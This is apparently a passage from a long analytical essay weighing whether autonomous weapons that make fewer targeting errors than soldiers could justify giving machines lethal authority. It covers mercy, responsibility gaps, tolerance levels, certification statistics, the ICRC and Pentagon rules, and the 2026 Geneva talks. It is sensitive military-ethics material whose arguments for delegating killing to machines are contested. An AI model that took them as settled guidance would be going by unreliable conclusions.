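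Heyns could reply that a human at least chose to fire the mortar and drop the bombs. But his standard for human control is fairly relaxed. He accepts that people may keep enough control by programming the weapon and having a real chance to override it, and he counts choosing an area without civilians as a form of human control. The commander might therefore satisfy him by choosing the area and the type of target and assigning a soldier who can stop the weapon in time. His objection is much stronger against a weapon that searches for targets for days across a province.

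### Does a machine decide anything?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects these moral objections more completely in a 2023 article, which Schwarz and Renic (2025) quote and answer in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Heller argues that critics wrongly treat the machine as if it made decisions like a person, when humans program it and determine what kinds of people and objects it will attack. He also argues that armies already use weapons and tactics that leave the exact victims unknown, such as "reconnaissance by fire," in which soldiers shoot into an area to find out whether an enemy is there. His most basic complaint is that the critics would forbid autonomous weapons even if these reduced civilian deaths. He lists many biases in human judgment and concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the law of war.

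Schwarz and Renic reply that the objection holds even if machines do not decide as people do, as long as they take over a role that used to depend on human judgment. A soldier who fires into a wood does not know whom he will hit, but unlike the machine, he knows what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

This reply is right about the machine, but it does not separate the two cases sharply enough. The commander who launches an autonomous drone also knows what it means to kill, and she knows as much about her victims as the soldier does about whoever is in the wood. The disagreement is about whether someone must have that understanding when the weapon fires, or whether having it earlier is enough. The longer the delay between launch and firing, and the larger the area the drone covers, the less her understanding is connected to any particular death.

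Much of the rest of their reply concerns how well the machines work. They note that Heller supports his claims about recognition with figures from companies, including an accuracy of nearly 95 percent from a promotional video for a product that detects hidden weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They also cite a report that people using Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. These are good reasons not to compare real soldiers with an ideal machine, but they do not answer Heller's complaint about the civilians a more accurate machine would save.

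### The chance of mercy

Leveringhaus thinks the dignity argument fails but offers another objection, the Argument from Human Agency. A soldier ordered to kill can refuse, and many have. That possibility is lost once someone launches an autonomous weapon, because nobody can then change their mind about killing the person it targets.

Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, a high military honor, but he escorted it to safety. In Heyns's terms, killing in war must normally be both lawful and, in a human's judgment, necessary in the particular case, and a machine removes the second requirement.

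Leveringhaus accepts that Stigler owed the crew nothing under the law of war, and he does not claim that enemy soldiers have a right to mercy. He argues that killing is often undesirable even when it is permissible, especially when the victim was merely in the wrong place. But because no right is at stake, he accepts that saving enough lives can justify losing the chance of mercy. He wants that threshold to be high, and he puts the burden of proof on those who would use the machine.

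The invented district shows roughly how often soldiers would have to show mercy to kill as few civilians as the system. The soldiers mark 40 fighters and 38 civilians, and the system marks 45 fighters and 19 civilians. If the soldiers spare one in ten of the people they mark, they kill 36 fighters and about 34 civilians, still 15 more civilians than the system. To match the system, they would have to spare half of the people they mark, or fewer if they were better at sparing civilians than fighters.

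The comparison changes if every death counts equally. The system kills 64 people. The soldiers would kill 78 if they spared no one, but fewer than 64 if they spared more than about 18 percent of those 78. So the importance of mercy depends partly on how much an enemy fighter's life should count. An ordinary comparison of targeting errors leaves this out because it treats his death as a success.

Designers could build some leniency into a machine, for example by having it ignore fighters who are running away. That would answer Heyns's fear that armies will set machines to use all the force the law allows. But such a rule has to be chosen in advance, so it would cover a case like Stigler's only if someone had thought of it. An army that keeps human discretion has to accept that it allows cruelty, as at My Lai, as well as mercy.

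Zając considers mercy the only argument from dignity that is valid and does not reduce to another objection, though he does not think it justifies a global ban. He also raises a related concern that a government with enough obedient machines would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, some of whom refuse to fight in wars they think are unjust. Fewer errors per strike would not remove this concern, because it is about how many wars are fought and whether they are just.

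### What a civilian would choose

A civilian in the commander's district might not care about any of this. Suppose that before the war she could choose whether the soldiers or the system would decide whom to kill. If the unit fired at everyone marked as a target, her risk of death would be 4 percent with the soldiers and 2 percent with the system. If she knew nothing else, she would have an excellent reason to choose the system.

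Her choice is a strong answer to anyone who opposes the machine for her sake. Doubling her risk against her wishes would be a strange way to respect her, even if, as a critic might say, nobody can consent to an undignified death. But because the choice is imaginary, it shows only that the commander could justify the system to her, not that she has agreed to the war or to anything else the army does.

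Civilians might choose differently if they knew more about how the system works. Suppose 50 of them have a brother in the militia and the system relies on phone contacts, so most of its mistakes fall on those 50.

| People in the district | Killed by the soldiers | Killed by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 900 civilians without a brother in the militia | 36 (4%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| 50 civilians with a brother in the militia | 2 (4%) | 15 (30%) |
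| 50 fighters | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |

The system still kills half as many civilians in total, but a man whose brother is a fighter would be far safer with the soldiers. The woman's choice cannot settle the matter for him. He could object that the system makes other civilians safer by treating his family as evidence against him. The commander could meet this objection to group evidence only by using a system whose errors fell less heavily on people like him.

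The fighters would also prefer the soldiers to the machine, but that preference alone is not a moral objection, because an enemy has no right to a less accurate attacker. A fighter objecting to the machine would have to appeal to dignity or mercy, and the woman cannot waive those claims for him.

Before a war, though, many people don't know which side of the line they will be on. Consider a young man who may have to join the militia, and let $z$ be the chance that he does. If he faces the average civilian's risk when he stays out, the system is safer for him when

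$$0.90z + 0.02(1-z) < 0.80z + 0.04(1-z)$$

which is true as long as $z$ is less than one in six. Someone who expected to be a civilian would choose the machine, and someone who expected to fight would not. Even people who cared only about their own survival would therefore disagree.

The woman's choice also doesn't reflect the effects on people who are in no danger. Heyns argues that autonomous killing can damage the dignity of the citizens in whose name it happens, because they no longer make the moral choice or answer for it. He also worries that people who never bear the burden of killing will do less to prevent the next war. The woman's preference is not evidence about either concern, although she might reasonably think her life matters more than the moral condition of the country attacking her.

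She might also ask for a third option, in which the unit fires only at people whom the soldiers and the system have each marked independently. Her average risk could then fall to about 1 percent, and a human would still have to decide to kill her.

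## Who answers for a wrongful death

A civilian who prefers the system for its lower risk could still be one of the 19 it kills. Her family would want somebody to answer for her death. Many critics think nobody can answer for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. If they are right, letting the machine decide would sacrifice accountability, which premise 6 leaves out.

### Four kinds of accountability

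People who are accountable for a death may owe an explanation, deserve blame, be liable to punishment, or have to pay compensation, and any one of these can apply without the others. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy published an account of what went wrong but punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

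These kinds of accountability also have different purposes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame gives victims' anger a legitimate target and strengthens shared rules. Punishment expresses public condemnation and deters others. An explanation can matter even when nobody did wrong, and AI can make it harder to give. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.

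A machine's error can therefore leave nobody to blame for a death, even though an institution can still answer for it. Suppose the commander's system has passed long and honest tests but mistakes a shepherd's staff for a rifle, and the shepherd is killed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the army can still compensate his family and show them the image that the software misclassified. If an engineer had known about this kind of mistake and hidden it, he would deserve blame, and a court might punish him.

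### Sparrow's argument

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias then imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting its own program to the traffic in a building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and the elevator's owner did nothing wrong, so nobody seems to be responsible.

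Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this idea to war. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and argues by elimination:

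1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because they could not predict or control what the machine would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine its choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

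He gives several reasons for the first premise. Killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin," and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also cannot enforce the laws of war if they have nobody to try.

An army could declare that the commander will take the blame. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander, who would be punished for something she did not control. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

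### Testing each step

The premise about programmers does not distinguish between two kinds of prediction. Engineers may be unable to predict which shepherd their software will misidentify, but they can measure how often it makes that mistake. They can be responsible for measuring that rate properly and reporting it honestly. An army can also stop the software from learning after the tests, so that it does not change in use the way Matthias's elevator does.

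The premise about the commander has drawn the most criticism. Himmelreich (2019) replies that it wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether their weapons do harm, since they can decide not to use them. But Himmelreich limits this claim to cases where there is a risk of harm only if the weapon is used. In the fewer-errors argument, both options carry that risk, because the commander's soldiers would kill civilians too. She still controls which risk people in the district face, and she owes them a reason for her choice.

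Others put even more responsibility on people in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes it through the military hierarchy. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows. Holding a commander responsible for everything goes too far if, for example, the manufacturer gave them false test results.

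*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets him drive alone is negligent. Whoever sends out a machine not competent to handle surrendering soldiers is responsible when it bombs them. This answers Sparrow's example well, but it doesn't cover a competent machine that makes a rare mistake.

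Sparrow's argument about the machine itself is stronger. He argues that only something whose suffering matters morally can be punished. If a machine could suffer in that way, sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. Nobody has good reason to think that software for recognizing rifles can suffer in that way.

The remaining premise, about just war, is weaker than it first appears. Sparrow accepts that sometimes no one is responsible for an accidental death, and he objects only to weapons that typically cause deaths for which no one is responsible. Large organizations also caused deaths like these long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has a fair excuse. People had final authority over the strike on the school in Minab, and the public was still waiting for the investigation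 report months later.

### A tolerated failure rate

Simpson and Müller propose treating a weapon's mistakes as engineers treat the failure of a bridge. A bridge has to withstand specified loads, temperatures and earthquakes. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

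They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. For a weapon, a government would set the rate of mistaken killings it will tolerate, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed in these duties would deserve blame. Some civilians would still die even if everyone fulfilled their duties, and nobody would deserve blame for those deaths. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a properly approved medicine injures a patient.

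The tolerance level has to satisfy two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The commander's system meets the first condition, since the average civilian's risk is 2 percent with the system and 4 percent with her soldiers. Under the second, she should not let the system decide alone when there is time for her soldiers and the system to mark each target independently, because requiring both would lower the risk further.

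An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a small chance of dying.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
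| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if nobody had done anything. Those people could reasonably object. Policy G is unequal too, but it leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, keeping the attacking army's soldiers out of danger and making the other country's civilians safer than before.

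This is true only if the weapon lowers the risk for every group of civilians. In the version of the commander's district where the system relied on phone contacts, the risk of death for civilians with a brother in the militia rose from 4 percent to 30 percent. They are like the unlucky million in policy F. A government would have to set tolerance levels for such groups as well as for the whole population.

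Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Simpson and Müller underestimate how much difference AI makes, including the risk that designers will avoid having to explain their work. Mistaken killings are also harder to detect than a bridge collapse, because an army often doesn't know whom it has killed. A limit on the rate of such killings therefore protects nobody unless someone independent counts them.

### What the law can punish

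International criminal law generally requires intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon she launched kills in a way she could not foresee while nobody can observe the weapon. But a commander who launches a drone to kill civilians still intends their deaths, even if she does not know which civilians it will kill.

Courts can also punish commanders who fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the knowledge required varies. In the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander must actually have had information that put him on notice of offenses. Knowing that there was some risk, however low, was not enough. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, also covers military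 commanders who "should have known." Both rules concern crimes by people under a commander's authority, so a court might find that they don't apply to a machine, which cannot form a criminal intent.

Good records would make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance. She might have a fair excuse if the system unexpectedly killed several shepherds, but not if investigators told her about the mistake and she sent the same software out again the next day.

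A state's legal responsibility does not depend on any individual's state of mind in the same way. Malik and colleagues point out that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried out the attack. But the state is responsible only if the attack broke the law, and an honest mistake made after every feasible precaution may be lawful. The dead person's family could then have no legal claim.

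The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a category of "war torts," serious violations of humanitarian law for which the state would have to answer even if no individual was at fault. A family could seek compensation without first finding a guilty programmer. Which deaths the state had to pay for would affect which weapons armies chose. Suppose a state had to pay $100,000 for each civilian its machines killed, but nothing for those its soldiers killed. In the commander's district, the state would pay $1.9 million if it used the system, which would kill 19 civilians, and nothing if it used soldiers, who would kill 38. If the same payment applied to both, using soldiers would cost $3.8 million, and the army would save money by choosing the safer option.

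Malik and colleagues want legislators to be able to demand an explanation. Their proposal, written for autonomous cyber weapons, would require a government to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorizing a deployment. The notice would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had identified who was in command and assessed proportionality. Committee members could also question the reviewers in private, because a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than in a written summary.

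The same procedure could work for drones, but an attack could be over before the notice arrived. Also, at most one of the six national oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues examined, including those of Britain, the United States and India, could lawfully receive such a notice today.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The three people who died at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators say the drone's operators chose the station and the kind of object to attack, then left the drone to find that object and steer toward it.

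Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to local air defense officials, the Russian tests had aimed at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centers. If the planners knew this was an ordinary civilian gas station, deliberately attacking it would be a war crime whatever guided the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the operators selected no victim, but leaves out that they chose where to send an explosive, and people are usually present at a gas station.

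Without a radio link, no operator could watch the drone's video. Its computer held targeting code and terrain images for navigation, but the published accounts don't mention a recording of its last seconds or anyone who approved the flight. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of this particular drone, so outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian officials for what was inside it.

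| Approach | Who would answer for the three deaths | What is still unknown or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The operators if the drone worked as its makers specified, the makers if it did not | The specification, and whether the software could change itself in use |
| Sparrow | Probably the commander, as with a stray artillery shell | The commander's name |
| Simpson and Müller | Officials who set no proper standard, engineers who failed to meet it, or commanders who ignored its limits | Whether Russia had a standard |
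| Himmelreich | The commander, if he could have chosen not to launch | Who he was and what orders he had |
| Criminal law | Whoever knowingly chose a civilian target | Names, and proof of what they knew |
| State responsibility or war torts | Russia | A way to make it pay |
| Legislative notification | Officials, who would have to explain the deployment | An independent legislature with the power to question them |

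Sparrow's entry reflects his 2007 concession that the autonomous weapons of the time were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. This drone seems closer to those than to the aircraft he imagined. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." The first known civilian deaths from a Russian autonomous drone are therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. The people responsible can't be punished because they are unidentified and out of reach, which would also be true if a pilot had flown the drone.

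Castellanos-Jankiewicz would also make companies liable for the systems they build. That makes sense for whoever trained the targeting software, but the case against Nvidia, which made the minicomputer, is much weaker. The company told The New York Times that it does not sell this consumer product in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. Its liability should depend on whether it could have prevented such sales at a reasonable cost.

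### Fewer deaths or someone to punish

Suppose none of these remedies worked, so that courts could punish the commander's soldiers for their mistakes but nobody for the system's. If the unit fired at everyone marked, it would kill 38 civilians when the soldiers did the marking and 19 when the system did. Choosing the soldiers for the sake of accountability would mean 19 more civilian deaths.

Whether this could be worthwhile depends on why accountability matters. One reason is that it prevents deaths, since soldiers who fear a court-martial may be more careful. But an error rate measured in war already includes the effect of that care, so it should not be counted again as a separate advantage. A test with actors might miss that effect, which is another reason for the commander to want evidence from the field.

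Accountability might also reduce civilian deaths over time. Suppose soldiers killed 38 civilians in the first year, and investigations and punishments cut that number by 10 percent each year, while the system kept killing 19 a year because nobody had a reason to fix it. The soldiers would kill fewer civilians than the system from the eighth year on, but their cumulative total would stay higher until the seventeenth. Even on assumptions this favorable to the soldiers, the benefit would come too late for most wars.

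A stronger argument from prevention concerns the people who launch the weapon. If a commander faces no consequences when the system kills the wrong people, she may use it more often, and more than twice as many attacks would cancel its advantage in the district. This is a good reason to hold her accountable for when and where she uses the system, but it doesn't require a soldier to choose each target.

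Accountability may also matter for its own sake. Punishing someone for a wrongful death can show the family that the victim's life mattered, even if it deters nobody. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute about responsibility gaps to an older disagreement over how important reactions such as blame and resentment are. Someone who thinks these reactions are central to morality will feel that compensation from a state is not enough.

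But soldiers who could be punished for a mistaken strike rarely are. There seems to be no public count, but well-known cases suggest this pattern. After American forces killed 42 people at the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished nobody. Leniency is sometimes right, because an honest mistake may not deserve punishment. But it means that leaving these decisions to soldiers gives most families only the possibility of seeing someone punished. If courts punished someone for one wrongful death in 20, the soldiers' 38 killings would lead to about two punishments, and about 36 families would see none.

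It is hard to believe that punishing two people, purely for its own sake, could justify 19 more deaths. A commander who chose the soldiers so that someone could be punished would also bear some blame. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that refusing to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself be a case of "dirty hands," the guilt that stays with leaders who do wrong for the sake of something they think more important. But if the system would kill 37 civilians instead of 38, the value of having someone to punish might reasonably justify choosing the soldiers.

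Premise 6 is therefore too strong, because giving the machine final authority can leave no chance of mercy and no one who can be punished for choosing the wrong target. These losses could outweigh a small advantage in accuracy, but probably not one that halves the number of civilians killed. The army can also replace much of the lost accountability. Before the system is used, a named officer can accept responsibility for its tested error rate and the limits on its use. If no officer is willing to do so, the commander should question whether the army believes its own test results. The army can also save the system's images and set aside money for the families of people it wrongly kills.

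## The standards that governments and companies apply

An officer who accepts responsibility for the system's error rate has to know how low that rate must be. Governments, companies and humanitarian organizations have set or proposed several tests for letting a machine make lethal decisions. A sufficiently accurate machine could pass some of these tests, but others require people to make certain judgments, so no machine could pass them, however accurate it was.

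### Certifying the machine

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed the most direct performance standard. In Technology and Society in 2019, she argued that states should require people to certify autonomous weapons instead of demanding "meaningful human control" over them. She thinks that phrase is too vague. It could mean that a person has to launch the weapon, but that person may be 4,000 miles from the target. It could also mean that a person watches the weapon until impact and can call it off, but that person would have a few seconds to catch a mistake while under great stress.

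Under Cummings's alternative, a senior decision-maker first certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the military must then prove that the weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to events as they happen. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and bridges, because it compares the ground below it with stored images and can hit a mapped target from more than 1,000 miles away. In 2019 she thought no weapon could meet it for moving targets, since image recognition often failed when a vehicle was in an unusual position. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but no army has published the proof she asked for.

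A machine could meet this standard through performance alone. But if the weapon is certified separately from the target, a missile that reliably hits its coordinates could pass certification and still destroy the school in Minab. Cummings writes that when people choose the wrong target, "the line of accountability is quite clear," but it was not clear to the public after Minab.

A government could set a fixed limit on errors instead of comparing the machine with people. Suppose it allows any weapon that hits the wrong target in at most 5 percent of strikes. In a city where soldiers err in 12 percent of strikes and a machine errs in 7 percent, the limit would rule out the better option. In a desert where soldiers err in 1 percent and the machine in 4 percent, the limit would allow a weapon that makes four times as many mistakes as the soldiers. A comparison gives the right answer in both places.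 But if soldiers erred in 40 percent of strikes and a machine in 35 percent, the machine would pass the comparison even though the army should probably not be attacking at all. A certifier could require the machine to pass both tests, as Simpson and Müller's tolerance level does.

Even a simple limit, such as an error rate below 5 percent, is hard to test. If a weapon makes no errors in 59 independent test strikes, the certifier can say with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. But a weapon with a true error rate of 4 percent would pass that test only about 9 percent of the time, so the test would reject most weapons that only just meet the limit. It could also approve a weapon that exceeds the limit if the maker could repeat the test. A weapon with a 6 percent error rate would pass about one test in 40, and would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts.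 The certifier would need a longer test that tolerates a few errors, and a record of every failed attempt.

Cummings also wants to end the legal protection that American weapons makers had against claims for battlefield accidents. Liability would give makers a reason to test weapons carefully before selling them, but also a reason to hide failures afterward. Somebody other than the maker would therefore have to keep the records.

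### Legal review

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, already requires its member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross says reviewers should consider how reliably an autonomous weapon selects targets and how accurately it hits them in all expected conditions. A weapon is unlawful in all circumstances if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, and a particular attack may be unlawful even with a weapon that can be directed at such a target.

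Better performance helps a weapon pass this review, but the ICRC also wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does. Otherwise, the paper argues, using it would be "tantamount to blind firing."

A weapon with a low, well-tested error rate is better than a blind one, even if no one can explain how it identifies targets. Soldiers often cannot explain how they recognized a rifle, and gunners can predict where a shell will land only as a range of probabilities. But a model's errors depend on its input, whereas a shell scatters in much the same way over every town. An explanation of how the model recognizes fighters would help a commander judge whether it will still work in a new area, which she cannot determine from a test score alone.

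The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. If developers retrained a drone's software every week to keep up with enemy camouflage, the state's lawyers would have to review it 52 times a year. States also disagree about what the law requires, and each reviews its own weapons, so two governments could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

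### Anthropic's refusal

On February 26, 2026, two days before the war with Iran began, the AI company Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive made the refusal conditional in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that the most advanced AI systems at the time were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the weapons would need proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

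The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. A more reliable model would not remove that objection, though with good guardrails it could remove his stated objection to autonomous weapons.

The statement does not specify how reliable a model would have to be, who would test it, or what would count as a guardrail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a newer model meets the condition, and Anthropic could keep refusing or give in without contradicting anything it has published.

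According to Amodei, the Pentagon insisted on contracts that allow "any lawful use." It threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove the restrictions. He pointed out that the last two threats conflict, since the label implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that its model is essential. The Pentagon applied the label in early March, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

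The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, and that an army cannot plan around a supplier's changing opinions. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. But a company that believes its product is too unreliable for a certain use has good reason not to sell it for that use, even if the use is legal. "Any lawful use" also requires no more accuracy than the law does.

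The refusal had a narrow effect on the war that followed. It did not cover the strikes that Claude reportedly helped to suggest, because people approved them, even if they looked at each target only briefly. Such a refusal also cannot keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield, since the drones in Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap consumer minicomputers.

### The Pentagon's directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semiautonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ..." The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to control the weapon by hand. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where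 and why to launch it.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after software changes. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this review if the need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle are exempt from the review.

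A good enough machine could pass the tests. It might also satisfy the requirement for human judgment, because that judgment can come before launch. If a commander chose the district and the hours and then let the system decide whom to shoot, senior Pentagon officials could approve this without breaking their own rule. The directive is therefore much less of an obstacle to the fewer-errors argument than its wording suggests. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without asking Congress, because it is a policy.

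Whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on whether it counts as autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions, because people cannot agree on what the term means. Someone could argue that a drone sent to hit any propane tank at one gas station is only semiautonomous, because its operator selected the group of targets. If officials accepted that argument, the drone could avoid senior review, even though nobody would know in advance which tank it would hit or who would be standing nearby.

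### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. For all others, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and would allow them only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

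Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban. The second would still forbid the commander to let her system fire on its own, even if it never made a mistake. The limits on place and supervision would be just as strict for a more accurate machine. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars also require human supervision and a way to switch the machine off or make it fail safely.

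One reason for the ban on targeting people is that their legal status can change in seconds. A civilian loses protection only while taking part in the fighting, and a fighter gains protection when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC doubts that any general description programmed in advance could cover every way people move and behave in war. This is a prediction about technology, and a machine that recognized surrender better than soldiers do would weaken it.

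The ICRC's other reasons would still apply to such a machine. It holds that the law requires people to judge an attack and does not let them delegate that duty to a machine. Since nobody judges each strike after launch, the commander would have to be sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it was active. She might be able to do this for a gun that fires at missiles over the sea, but could hardly do it for a drone that spends a week looking for fighters among 950 civilians. The ICRC (2022) also bases the ban on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity," which have the same strengths and weaknesses as the arguments about dignity and mercy.

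The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent, regarding them as crude autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most of them decided this was not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban mines designed to be triggered by a person. The comparison is limited because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. A machine that could do so better than a human soldier would lack the defect that made mines so harmful to civilians.

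Compliance with a ban is easier to check than compliance with an error-rate standard. Investigators can learn from a drone's wreckage whether it had a link to an operator, but not how often such drones hit the wrong target.

The commander would also lose less from the ban than it first appears. The position paper does not cover software that only helps people decide, so she could still use the system and fire only at people whom it and her soldiers had each marked independently. In the invented district, that kills fewer civilians than using the system alone. The ban would do the most harm where there is no time for a second judgment and a machine would kill fewer civilians than hurried soldiers would.

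### What states agreed in Geneva

In 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to write some of these limits into law. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The chair of the treaty's expert group told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted a report on September 4 after three years of work. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the report defined lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control, but campaigners complained that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

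The next question was whether to begin negotiating a binding treaty. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that states negotiate for 15 days each year and finish by 2028. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots cited in Jurist.

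Russia and the United States opposed that mandate. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. At about 2:00 a.m. on November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and the draft no longer contained them by 3:30 a.m.

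Under the adopted text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only afterward whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

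The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, under which the experts worked only on "elements of an instrument." But it does not commit the members to any rule, and Russia and the United States can still block one. Løvold thinks supporters should now work outside the convention. Most states did this to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States joined that treaty. Until at least 2028, each government will probably keep choosing its own standard.

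### When an opponent delegates first

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters and have an initial capability by October 1, 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

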